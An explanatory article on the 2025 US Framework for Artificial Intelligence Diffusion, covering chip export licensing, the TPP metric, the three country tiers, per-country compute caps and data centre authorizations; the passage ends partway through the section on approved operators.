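# The 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion and its rescission

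## Export licences for AI chips before January 2025

The diffusion rule, or *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was a US regulation that required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. It sorted countries into three groups, capped the computing power that could go to the middle group, and let approved data centre operators exceed the caps if they met security conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published the rule on 15 January 2025. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it on 19 November 2026.

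BIS had restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022 under the Export Administration Regulations, which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most of the diffusion rule's terminology came from those earlier controls, and several of the disputes about them carried over to the new rule.

### Why chips, and why US law reaches them

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters as the model processes data. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, and a developer can finish it in a reasonable time only by spreading it over thousands of specialised chips that calculate in parallel. A law firm's analysis of the diffusion rule, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), therefore puts large clusters of advanced chips first among the things a government can control if it wants to control training.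 Most such chips are made outside the United States. Nvidia, the Californian company that designs the H100 and its successors, has them made mainly in Taiwan. US law reaches them through "foreign direct product" rules, which apply US export law to an item made abroad if specified American technology or software was used to make it or to build the plant that produced it. Since most advanced chips depend on some American software or technology, a shipment from Taiwan to Saudi Arabia can need a US licence. Gibson Dunn thinks BIS's use of these rules has arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them abroad.

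### How a licence works

An exporter first classifies the product using the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains. BIS's *Part 738* divides the list into ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (aerospace), each with the same five groups. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where 3 is the electronics category, A is the first group, and the remaining digits identify the entry. Computers and circuit boards that contain such chips have their own entry, 4A090, and mostly follow the same rules.

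The exporter next checks the destination and the buyer. If the regulations impose no licence requirement for that item, country and buyer, the exporter can ship without a licence, a status known in the trade as "no licence required". If a requirement does apply, the exporter may still be able to use a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without applying, provided that the exporter meets stated conditions. The two are easy to confuse because neither involves an application, but an exporter who breaks the conditions of an exception has exported illegally. Exporters usually check BIS's country groups to find out whether an exception is available for a given country, as the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* explains.

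If no licence exception applies, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application with other departments under a policy it has already announced. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they have a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial reverses this and effectively bans most commercial sales. Under case-by-case review, officials consider each application without a presumption either way.

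BIS can change how it reviews licence applications without changing which exports need a licence. In January 2026, for instance, it moved some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review under strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence for these chips after the change.

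At the end of 2024, a seller needed no licence to export H100 chips to a Polish company in Warsaw. Exporting them to a Saudi company in Riyadh required a licence, with a presumption of approval. Exports to Shanghai also required a licence, but with a presumption of denial. The presumption of denial also applied to a buyer in Riyadh that was a subsidiary of a Chinese company.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

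Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and manufacturers by convention count it as two operations, hence the 2. In practice, then, the first two factors together are the speed printed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Including it puts fast arithmetic on small numbers and slower arithmetic on large ones on the same scale.

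Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

With 8-bit numbers, the chip runs about twice as fast but the bit length is halved, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed about twice as high, which the chip reaches only on "sparse" data, where it can skip some of the multiplications. The notes exclude that figure and count only "dense" operations. A million TPP is equivalent to about 63 H100s.

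The main threshold in 3A090 is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it in 2023 because buyers could otherwise avoid the threshold by buying a larger number of smaller chips. The strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, also covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres is well under the 4,800 threshold, but it is still covered because its density is about 6.7.

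The next category down, 3A090.b, covers less powerful chips that BIS thought a well-resourced developer could still use to train large systems. BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing for these chips and for the most powerful gaming chips. An exporter to China had to notify BIS before the first shipment and wait up to 25 days to learn whether the government objected. The exception never covered data centre chips of the H100's class.

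Total processing performance (TPP) measures only a chip's arithmetic performance, not its memory or the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Both matter a good deal in training, so two chips with equal TPP may not be equally useful. TPP is a practical unit for adding up shipments because anyone with a datasheet can calculate it.

### From China to 46 destinations

The first controls, in October 2022, were aimed at China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed licence requirements on certain advanced chips and the computers containing them, and on a wider set of goods intended for supercomputers in China. BIS justified the controls by saying that China was putting vast resources into modernising its armed forces, partly by drawing civilian technology into military use, and that advanced computing could help with weapons design and surveillance.

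A year later, BIS rewrote the thresholds because some chips just outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training as the chips they covered. Citing "credible open source reporting", BIS also wrote that Chinese companies were getting around the controls by buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China that contained them. It also wanted to make diversion harder, meaning the movement of exported chips to a buyer or country that could not lawfully receive them.

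From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement covered far more countries. BIS selected them using its existing Country Group D, which lists countries that raise particular concerns. The requirement applied to countries in column D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (US arms embargo), unless they also appeared in A:5 or A:6, which list close partners. In the November 2024 version of these country groups, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, 46 destinations met these criteria, or 44 excluding China and Macau.

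BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Macau and the 23 members of Country Group D:5, which included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. (Gibson Dunn's analysis also lists Cyprus in D:5, but Cyprus does not appear anywhere in Group D in BIS's own table.) Applications for the other 22 countries subject to the licence requirement had a presumption of approval. These countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Egypt, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam.

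The licence rules relied on Country Group D, an older table that sorts countries by concerns such as missiles and arms embargoes. Those concerns are at best a rough guide to where chips might be diverted. Exports to the Gulf states needed licences, but exports to Malaysia and Singapore, which are trading hubs with busy electronics industries, needed none because neither country was in Group D. Membership can also change for diplomatic reasons, and by August 2026 BIS had removed the United Arab Emirates from the group.

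The 2023 package partly addressed this by basing licence requirements on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), BIS set a worldwide licence requirement for controlled chips going to any company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent there. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence where a Singaporean company did not, and BIS reviewed its application with a presumption of denial. The test depends on the seller knowing who owns the buyer, which front companies are set up to hide.

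### Early objections

BIS issued both rounds as interim final rules, inviting public comment after they were issued rather than on a draft. It received 43 responsive comments on the first round, which covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Some asked for more consultation and more time to prepare. BIS answered that a six-month delay would also have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile equipment. The diffusion rule was an interim final rule too, but BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it and announced its rescission before that period ended.

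A member of Congress passed on a constituent's more fundamental objection, that broad American controls would leave a vacuum for foreign products, including Chinese ones, to fill. BIS replied that it shared the concern about acting alone and meant to keep its controls as focused as possible. That position was easier to defend in 2023, when the restrictions centred on China and countries where BIS feared diversion, than it would be for a rule covering the whole world.

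### Approval in advance for data centres

Licensing each sale separately suits small orders better than the large batches of chips that data centre operators buy over several years. Under BIS's validated end user (VEU) programme, the government vets a buyer in advance, and exporters can then ship to it without a separate licence for each sale. The programme served approved companies in China and India until October 2024, when BIS added a version for data centres in other countries where chips needed a licence, except countries in D:5.

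The vetting was heavy. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to:

- list its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it;
- disclose dealings with organisations on US restricted-party lists;
- describe its physical security, its cybersecurity and its control over employees' access;
- estimate how much computing power each intended use required.

Applicants also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A committee drawn from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then judged the application. Approval could carry conditions, such as a ban on access for people working for countries of concern or a limit on the computing power the operator could provide to them. Approved operators had to report to BIS twice a year.

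In addition to the company's own promises, its national government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A private firm's access to chips therefore came to depend partly on diplomacy. The diffusion rule took this idea much further when it split the programme into a universal and a national form.

The programme's reach was still small in 2024. It offered a way to avoid a licence requirement, so operators in Malaysia or India, where no such requirement applied, had little reason to disclose their customer lists to the US government.

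### Who still needed no licence at the end of 2024

BIS changed its rules again in December 2024, expanding the controls on advanced chip products and chipmaking equipment and adding further foreign direct product rules, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

Most countries could still buy H100s in any quantity without a licence, provided the buyer had no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. These were all the countries outside Group D, plus Israel and Taiwan, which are in the group but were not subject to the chip licence requirement. They included the whole European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye, India, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and Mexico, and most of Africa and Latin America. BIS did not cap the computing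 power these countries could buy and, because it received no licence applications for these sales, had no routine occasion to ask who would use the chips.

The controls on chip sales also did not cover remote access, which means using chips in a data centre over a network without taking possession of them. A Chinese developer that could not buy H100s could rent time on them from a data centre in a third country. BIS knew this, and in October 2023 it asked cloud companies and others to comment on possible further rules, including a duty to check who their customers were. Gibson Dunn says the gap had troubled the drafters for several years.

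## How the rule sorted countries

The diffusion rule ended the "no licence required" status that most of the world had for advanced AI chips. A seller would need a licence to send an H100 to London or Warsaw as well as to Shanghai. BIS used a licence exception to restore most of the freedom that the closest US allies had before. Countries under a US arms embargo remained under their existing restrictions, and all others faced a cap on the chips they could receive.

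### One licence requirement, three review policies

The new requirement covered exports "to or within any destination worldwide", so it applied even to a sale between two companies in the same foreign country. BIS also rewrote the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, replacing its references to Country Group D with the word "worldwide". Without that change, an H100 made in Taiwan and shipped to France might not have come under US law.

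The requirement applied to chips in 3A090.a and to computers containing them. The weaker chips in 3A090.b stayed under the older requirement, which applied only to countries in Group D. Most gaming chips were also exempt, including those powerful enough for 3A090.a. BIS already had a licence exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and it extended that exception to every country except Macau and those in Country Group D:5.

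The rule then sorted countries into three groups through its policies for reviewing applications. Lawyers and analysts called the groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, but those names do not appear in the rule's operative text.

| Group | Members | How BIS would review a licence application |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | In Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and four Nordic countries (Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). Elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, plus the United States itself | Presumption of approval, though a licence exception made most applications unnecessary |
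| Tier 2 | All other countries | Presumption of approval until licensed chips used up the country allocation, then a policy of denial |
| Tier 3 | Macau and Country Group D:5: Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China (including Hong Kong), Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe | Presumption of denial |

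BIS created the Tier 1 list for the rule, as supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the export regulations. The list includes the United States because the rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, and American companies abroad have to pass that test. The supplement had a second paragraph for countries that gave the United States commitments on chip security, called government assurances, in return for a larger allocation. That paragraph listed no countries when BIS published the rule.

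For Tier 3, BIS relied on Country Group D:5, which follows the State Department's arms embargoes. A note to BIS's own table gives the State Department's list priority if the two differ. A decision about weapons sales could therefore move a country into or out of the strictest group. For example, the State Department suspended its embargo on Cyprus one year at a time, so a failure to renew the suspension could have put a member of the European Union in the same group as China.

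Tier 2 took in about 150 countries with little in common. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, points out that the tier put Singapore alongside Yemen. Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and 20 other Tier 2 countries already needed licences, with a presumption of approval and no cap, so the cap was the main change for them. The licence requirement itself was new for India, Switzerland, Poland and the rest.

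### The exception for allies

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) was what would let a company in Tokyo or Paris go on buying chips without a licence. The operative text, which an online archive reproduces in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets out these steps:

1. The exporter checks that the buyer is in a Tier 1 country and that its headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters are in Tier 1 countries too. The buyer, for this purpose, is the company that will own the chips.
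2. The exporter tells the buyer how the Commerce Control List classifies the chips.
3. The buyer signs a certification, which it has to do only once. It promises not to pass the chips to prohibited users, or to any company located or headquartered outside Tier 1, without permission from BIS. It also promises not to rent them to such a company for training the most advanced AI models.
4. If the buyer is receiving chips with a cumulative TPP of 253 million, the exporter sends the certification to BIS before the first shipment.
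5. With each shipment, the exporter tells the buyer in writing that it is using the exception.

A TPP of 253 million is equivalent to about 16,000 H100s. One paragraph of the rule required exporters to submit every certification, but a later one limited this requirement to buyers at 253 million. The rule also did not specify the period for adding up the total.

BIS made the requirement worldwide partly to see where advanced chips were going and who was using them. It would learn a good deal about Tier 2 purchases, but in Tier 1 it would normally learn only about the largest ones, which is in tension with that aim.

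In a 2025 fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House said that no restrictions applied to chip sales to the 18 allies. This was nearly true of purchases, but the rule restricted some of what buyers could do with the chips afterward. A French cloud company could buy as many H100s as it liked, but it needed permission from BIS to resell them to a Portuguese customer or rent them to a Swiss laboratory for training a frontier model (one of the most advanced at the time).

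### Location and headquarters

Since November 2023, BIS had applied a headquarters test to companies from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The framework applied a similar test to every company from outside Tier 1, so a buyer's treatment could depend as much on where its parent company was headquartered as on where the buyer was located.

A data centre in Ireland, a Tier 1 country, would be ineligible for License Exception AIA if its parent company were Chinese, and BIS would review a licence application with a presumption of denial. Little changed for such a buyer, because the 2023 rules had already put it in that position.

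At the end of 2024, a Swiss company's subsidiary in Germany could buy H100s in any quantity without a licence. Under the diffusion rule, it could not use License Exception AIA because its parent was in Tier 2, so it needed a licence for all but small orders. A German-owned competitor in the same town could still buy them without a licence.

License Exception AIA covered chips only for buyers located in Tier 1. An American cloud company building a data centre in Poland did not qualify, even though it was headquartered in Tier 1, because Poland was not in that tier. The company needed either a licence or the universal authorization, an advance approval that BIS created for data centre operators headquartered in Tier 1.

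It is less clear how BIS would have reviewed licence applications for the German and Polish sites. The uncapped presumption of approval applied to exports to a Tier 1 country *or* to a company headquartered in one. The capped presumption applied to exports to a country outside Tier 1 *or* to a company headquartered in one. Each buyer qualified under both, so its applications would have started with a presumption of approval, but BIS might have refused them once an allocation ran out.

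For the Polish site, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a page of questions and answers, suggests that the cap applied, because chips licensed to a company without advance approval count against the host country's allocation. The rule's preamble suggests otherwise, because it ties the capped policy to buyers headquartered outside Tier 1. The German case is odder, because BIS counted chips by destination and did not intend Germany to have a cap. BIS abandoned the rule before exporters needed these questions resolved.

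(Read literally, the Irish data centre also qualified for both denial and approval. But the preamble applies the presumption of denial to any company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, and BIS wrote that it was not changing its strict rules for those countries.)

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that BIS had originally put the test for Chinese and other embargoed companies in a section on end users, and that the diffusion rule moved it elsewhere for the most powerful chips. That move made it unclear, once BIS began to undo the diffusion rule, whether a Chinese subsidiary in, say, Singapore still needed a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it did.

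### What BIS was trying to achieve

BIS based its earlier controls on the view that even a small number of advanced chips could help the armed forces of certain countries. In the preamble to the diffusion rule, it added a concern about large numbers of chips in almost any country, because a large enough cluster can train a frontier model.

BIS wrote in the preamble that exporting powerful chips or models anywhere increases the risk of theft or diversion, and it thought some risk remained even with a vetted buyer in an allied country. But it also wrote that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless trusted foreign companies could buy chips in large numbers, and that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead.

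BIS tried to steer the largest training clusters towards countries where it thought diversion and misuse were relatively unlikely. It also wanted developers who stored the most advanced American models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) abroad to do so only under strict security. BIS hoped that slowing the spread of the largest clusters would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards. It imposed no new limits on using those models through ordinary applications.

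*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule as an attempt to balance several competing aims in a single formula. These aims do not all support the same parts of the rule. The risk of diversion is a good reason to license sales to trading hubs, where goods change hands often, but a weaker reason to cap a country like Switzerland, unless BIS had evidence of diversion there. The caps make more sense as a way of deciding where companies train frontier models.

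In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. The White House fact sheet also referred to "keeping frontier training at home". The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) criticized this aim, arguing that it implied a two-tiered world order in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest.

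### How Tier 1 was chosen

The preamble gives two criteria for Tier 1. The government must have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country must have an "ecosystem" that encourages firms to use advanced AI in ways that serve the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The preamble then lists the countries without making findings about any of them individually.

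Outside observers tried to infer how the rule had sorted countries. Gibson Dunn thought the Tier 2 countries shared one trait, which was that in Washington's view they had not yet adopted controls on AI chips and computing power like those of the United States and the rest of Tier 1. The Diplomat described the 18 allies in Tier 1 as countries that had explicitly aligned their China policies with Washington's. These explanations overlap, since adopting American-style chip controls is one way of aligning with Washington on China. Both leave much room for judgement, particularly over what counts as alignment.

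Tier 1 differed from column A:5 of BIS's country groups, an existing list of close partners that BIS could have used instead. BIS put Austria, Greece, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland in Tier 2, although all five are in A:5. It also put Taiwan, which is not in A:5, in Tier 1. So BIS made a new judgement about which countries to trust with AI chips, and it differed from the one BIS had made for other sensitive goods.

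The rule placed 10 European Union member states in Tier 1: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 were in Tier 2: Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal, Luxembourg and the three Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania). The rule also split NATO, with 13 members in Tier 1, counting the United States, and 19 outside it.

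Goods normally move freely between EU countries, but under the diffusion rule a company in Dresden would have needed permission from the US government to sell a large batch of its H100s to a buyer in Prague, 120 kilometres away. European governments protested against this division of the EU.

Gibson Dunn's explanation could in principle justify putting EU members in different tiers. The EU has a common regulation on exports of sensitive goods, but national authorities issue the licences and can add their own controls, so enforcement can differ between members. But BIS did not identify any shortcoming in Polish or Portuguese controls. It also explained how a Tier 2 country could raise its allocation through government assurances, but not how to join Tier 1.

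### The timetable

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025. Data centre operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions. Shipments already on their way on 15 May could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June.

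The deadline for public comments was also 15 May, so companies would have had to start complying before BIS could consider all their comments. BIS estimated that the rule would add 800 submissions to its paperwork, which is few for a licence requirement covering the whole world.

Companies could use the new licence exceptions as soon as BIS published the rule, and chips licensed from 13 January counted towards each country's allocation. BIS set up a public dashboard showing how much of its allocation each country had used, and last updated it on 10 February 2025.

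## The caps on computing power per country and per buyer

BIS gave every Tier 2 country the same allocation, a total TPP of 790 million for 2025 through 2027. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated that this equals 49,901 H100 chips, each with a TPP of 15,831. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Malta, with about half a million. A new licence exception kept small orders outside the allocation, and data centre operators that BIS had approved in advance had separate quotas.

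### How BIS counted chips

Each time BIS approved a licence application, it would add the TPP of the chips to the destination country's total, which started from zero in 2025 and excluded chips already in the country. Applicants had to attach a purchase order or a firm contract for the quantity they wanted to export, and they normally had a year to ship it. These conditions made it harder for a company to reserve part of an allocation for chips it might never buy.

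Each country's allocation was a single total for 2025 through 2027. CSIS points out that if companies used it up in 2025, the country could import no more chips under it until after 2027. One sentence in the preamble refers to chips licensed "in a given calendar year", but under the operative text, which AGORA reproduces, BIS was to add up licences "cumulatively beginning in 2025".

BIS also described the allocation as an "installed base", meaning the chips in place in a country at any one time, and wrote that chips would stop counting once they were lost, damaged, relocated, resold or no longer working. This does not fit well with counting licences, because a purchase order shows how many chips a country was due to receive, not how many it still has. The provision is also odd in a rule against diversion, because a missing chip would free up room under the cap for another.

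*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, says the "policy of denial" that applied above the cap meant BIS would refuse applications. On paper, the rule was therefore stricter for chips going to Portugal after its allocation had run out than for chips going to China, where applications faced only a presumption of denial.

The licensing policy did not divide a country's allocation among buyers, so the first large applicant could take most of it. Patel and colleagues calculated that one cloud company could use up a country's allocation with a single cluster of about 13,000 GB300s, which are among Nvidia's newer chips.

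Government assurances could raise a country's allocation by up to 100%, to a TPP of 1.58 billion (about 99,800 H100s), but BIS did not promise the full increase. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), an analysis from the research firm Rhodium Group, takes these assurances to mean aligning with US chip controls. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks, and an applicant that wanted to exceed the cap could prompt them by giving BIS contact details for officials in the foreign government.

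### The exception for small orders

License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) let a buyer receive chips with a total TPP of up to 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s, each calendar year without a licence. "Low" referred to the total quantity, and the exception covered the same powerful chips as the allocation. Buyers anywhere outside Tier 3 could use it unless their headquarters or ultimate parent was in Tier 3.

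The procedure was fairly simple:

1. The buyer certifies that it has not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year, and agrees not to pass the chips to prohibited users.
2. If the shipment's TPP reaches 3.2 million (about 200 H100s), the exporter notifies BIS before sending it.
3. The exporter ships directly to the buyer. It cannot sell through a distributor, and nobody can use the exception for a sale within one country.
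4. The exporter sends BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of the shipment.
5. The buyer notifies BIS when it reaches its limit for the year.

The limit covered purchases from all suppliers combined. The operative text defined the buyer as the "ultimate parent entity", so a company could not multiply its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. It did not specify whether two public universities owned by the same state would share one limit.

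The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quickly made the exception usable. Its notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), dated 29 January, gave exporters the code to enter in the US government's electronic filing system.

The exception loosened the rules for buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia who had needed a licence for even one H100. The White House said the rule streamlined licensing for large and small orders. That was fair for small orders in Riyadh, but not in Kuala Lumpur, where they had needed no licence.

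Patel and colleagues called the exception a loophole. They argued that smugglers may already buy in small quantities and that a network of front companies could keep doing so, though with more of a paper trail. Thirty apparently unrelated buyers could import about 51,000 H100s in one year, more than a country's allocation for all three years, and none of those chips would count against the allocation.

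### Why newer chips used up the caps faster

The number of chips a cap allows is the cap divided by the TPP of one chip, so it falls as chips get faster. The table uses estimates from Patel and colleagues and from CSIS, rounded for the two newer Nvidia chips.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Country allocation, 2025–2027 | Allocation with the full 100% increase | Small-order limit per buyer per year |
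|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,831 | 49,901 | 99,802 | 1,699 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 22,000 | about 44,000 | about 750 |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | about 13,200 | about 26,300 | about 450 |

CSIS extended the calculation using an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. If that trend held, by 2027 a country's allocation would cover only about 6,400 of that year's chips.

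Measured by TPP, 13,200 GB300s can do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s, so the falling number of chips does not mean less computing power. CSIS presents the falling number as a cap that becomes more restrictive, but the allocation would have become tighter mainly in comparison with Tier 1, where companies could buy each new generation in any quantity.

TPP exaggerates some improvements because only a chip's highest value counts. A chip whose largest gains are in 4-bit arithmetic uses up an allocation faster than its speed at 8 or 16 bits would justify. Datasheets can also overstate a chip's speed. Patel and colleagues put the H100's achievable speed more than 25% below the advertised one, and thought the caps might lead Nvidia and AMD to advertise lower speeds.

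Chips below the control threshold did not count toward the caps. Goujon and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip that a Tier 2 country could import without using any of its allocation.

### Three buyers in one country

Suppose that three organisations in Poland want H100s in 2025, and that no one has yet used any of the Polish allocation.

A university that wants 1,000 chips for a research cluster can buy them directly from an exporter under the small-order exception, because their combined TPP is about 15.8 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its press release that such orders do not count against the allocation. If the university buys the same chips through a Polish dealer, the exception does not apply, so the sale needs a licence and the chips count against the allocation.

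If a Polish cloud firm without advance approval wants 20,000 H100s, its supplier has to apply for a licence. The chips use about 317 million TPP of Poland's allocation, which leaves room for about 29,900 more H100s. If the Bureau of Industry and Security later approves the firm as a national operator, the firm gets its own quota, and purchases under that quota do not count against Poland's allocation, according to the bureau's questions and answers. The answer does not make clear whether the first 20,000 chips would stop counting too.

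The third buyer is an American cloud company that wants 35,000 chips. If it has the universal authorization, none of them count against Poland's allocation, though it must stay within limits on the share of its computing power that it places in Tier 2 countries. Without the authorization, the questions and answers indicate that the chips do count. The order would then exceed what remains after the Polish firm's purchase by about 5,100 chips.

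The result depends heavily on timing. If the Polish firm had waited for approval before buying, the whole allocation would have been free when the American company applied. Patel and colleagues saw a related problem for companies unsure whether BIS would approve them. Companies that kept buying while they waited could use up the ordinary allowances and then be turned down.

Most gaming chips also would not have counted in any of these cases, nor would chips that a private company was only storing or building into products under a separate exception for supply chains.

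### The allocation and the largest clusters

BIS wrote that its licensing policy would let companies in Tier 2 countries develop any model short of the frontier. A rough calculation suggests that, at first, the allocation was large enough for somewhat more than that. BIS set its threshold for controlling the most advanced models at 10²⁶ training operations. If 49,901 H100s ran at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would perform

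49,901 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

and would reach 10²⁶ in about two months. One buyer would need the entire allocation to do this, and other parts of the rule restricted such training outside Tier 1. A buyer with only one year's small-order limit would need nearly five years.

The largest clusters were already bigger than a Tier 2 country's allocation. The AI company xAI had about 100,000 H100s in its Colossus cluster in Memphis in late 2024, twice the number such a country could license over three years.

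BIS's quotas for approved national operators show that it expected clusters to grow quickly. It set them about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. The quota for early 2026 therefore implies that BIS expected a leading cluster to contain about 120,000 H100s or their equivalent in early 2025, and the quota for 2027 implies about 320,000 in early 2026. By this measure, a country's whole allocation equalled about 42% of one leading cluster in early 2025 and 16% a year later. Even with the full increase for government assurances, it would have equalled less than a third of a leading cluster in early 2026.

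### Which countries would have reached the cap

Forecasts of data centre construction usually give electrical power instead of chip counts, so comparing the allocation with them requires converting it to power. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, and CSIS puts the same generation of chips at up to 130 kilowatts per rack. A full allocation of GB300s would fill about 183 racks and draw about 24 megawatts, before cooling. An allocation of the less efficient H100s might draw three times as much.

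Companies in Malaysia were planning far more than that. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, expected the country's data centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's newest AI chips. The allocation would have filled at most a few per cent of that half. CSIS judged that Malaysia would be hit hardest, particularly because much of the planned capacity was not for large American cloud companies, which could expect to get the universal authorization.

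CSIS put India second, with about 3,000 megawatts planned. More of India's capacity was tied to American cloud companies, which gave it some protection. CSIS also expected Brazil to be the most affected country in Latin America, but Brazil's largest project, a 4,750-megawatt "AI City", was still a proposal. In the United Arab Emirates, the AI company G42 and its data centre business Khazna had 406 megawatts planned across 13 sites. This was also well above what the allocation could fill, although CSIS thought the country was well placed to get separate quotas for its own operators.

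Most Tier 2 countries would probably not have reached the cap. According to CSIS, only four had more than 1,000 megawatts of AI data centre capacity planned, compared with nine of the 18 allies in Tier 1. Even if all the planned data centres had been built, a country would have reached its cap only if enough of their chips had needed individual licences.

The sums involved were small by the industry's standards. CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion. Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* reports that Southeast Asia gained more than $55 billion of investment in 2025, which includes more than chips.

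Patel and colleagues estimated that purchases of AI chips would account for more than 5,000 megawatts of data centre capacity in Tier 2 countries by 2027, though they did not think the rule put all of it at risk. They expected many of the affected chips to go to large American cloud companies operating abroad, or to data centres in Tier 1, so total shipments might not fall much. Local operators without advance approval stood to lose the most, especially those that had already started building.

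## Approved data centre operators and their security conditions

Data centre operators could avoid the country allocation by getting advance approval from BIS. BIS had run a programme for this since October 2024, and the diffusion rule split it in two. A universal authorization (UVEU) let a company from a Tier 1 country build in most of the world, and a national authorization (NVEU) let a company build in one country. Operators with either authorization had to accept limits on how many chips they installed and conditions on their ownership, security and record-keeping.

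### Who could apply and where they could build

Under the operative text that AGORA reproduces, the two authorizations differed in several ways:

| | Universal (UVEU) | National (NVEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies headquartered in Tier 1 or with an ultimate parent there | Companies from any country outside Tier 3 |
| Where they could build | Any country outside Tier 3 | One country outside Tier 3 for each approval |
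| Limit on chips | Shares of the company's total computing power | A fixed quota for each company in each country |
| Customers | No list required | A list with the application and every six months |
| Location of chips | Advance notice of new sites and of moves between countries | An explanation of how the company would verify that chips stayed in the country |
| Government assurances | Not needed for approval | Optional in one passage, required in another |

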